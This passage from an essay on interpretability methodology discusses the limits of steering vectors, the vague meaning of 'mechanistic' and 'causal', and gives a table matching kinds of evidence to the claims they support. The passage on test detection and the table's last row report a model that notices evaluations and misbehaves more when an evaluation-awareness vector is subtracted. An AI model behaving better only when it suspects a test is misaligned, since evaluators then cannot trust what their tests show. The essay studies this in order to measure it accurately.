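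The pragmatic view is convincing when researchers can directly measure whether they have met their goal. If they want a model to refuse more harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, they can count refusals on fresh requests of both kinds, and it doesn't matter whether the steering vector represents harm. But when a model detects that it is being tested, researchers can't directly observe how it would have behaved otherwise. They use the steered model as a substitute, which is justified only if the vector stops the model from detecting the test and changes little else. They therefore need evidence about what the vector does inside the model.

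### "Mechanistic" has the same problem

Nanda and colleagues say that their approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability and that the label is unimportant. People already disagreed about what the label meant. Joshi and colleagues complain that words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" mean different things in different papers, and they cite a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe in support.

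In philosophy of science, a mechanistic explanation describes how causes produce their effects. Mueller and colleagues observe that work in mechanistic interpretability doesn't have to meet this definition, and that practitioners often describe the field as reverse-engineering networks. Training a sparse autoencoder counts as mechanistic work by that description, although it only finds patterns in recorded activations, without any intervention. Readers therefore can't infer from the word "mechanistic" that anyone tested a cause, or from "causal" which kind of cause they tested.

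### Sentences that match the evidence

Writers can be more exact by stating what the researchers changed, what they measured and on which inputs. In their checklist, Joshi and colleagues also ask authors to name the alternatives they haven't ruled out. The examples below are invented, except the last row, which uses the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported | Missing test |
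|---|---|---|---|
| A probe on layer 6 predicts sentiment in new reviews | "Sentiment is decodable from layer 6." | "The model uses the sentiment information in layer 6." | Change that information and measure the output |
| Patching a head from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt changes the pronoun | "On these prompts, the head carries part of the effect of the changed word." | "This head is the mechanism for gender." | Patch in the other direction, test other heads and combinations, and vary the prompts |
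| Replacing a component with its average lowers accuracy | "With this replacement, accuracy falls by 20 points on these questions." | "The component stores the answers." | Patch between questions with different answers, and try other replacement values |
| Adding a vector makes answers more honest | "Adding this vector at layer 15 increases honest answers to these questions." | "The vector represents honesty." | Vary honesty separately from tone and topic, and patch along the vector between real inputs |
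| Swapping a subspace gives the output that an algorithm predicts | "The network matches the algorithm on 95 per cent of the swaps sampled." | "The network runs this algorithm." | Try rival algorithms, new inputs, an untrained network and a patch of the whole component |
| A method with an identifiability theorem finds a coordinate for sentiment | "If the theorem's assumptions hold, this coordinate recovers the sentiment that varied between the paired texts." | "The model uses this coordinate to judge sentiment." | Check the assumptions, then change the coordinate and measure the output |
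| Subtracting a vector for evaluation awareness raises misaligned behaviour from 0 to 8 per cent | "The model misbehaves in 8 per cent of these tests with the vector subtracted." | "The model would misbehave 8 per cent of the time if it didn't suspect a test." | Check for unspoken awareness, steer on prompts the model takes to be real, and compare with more realistic tests |
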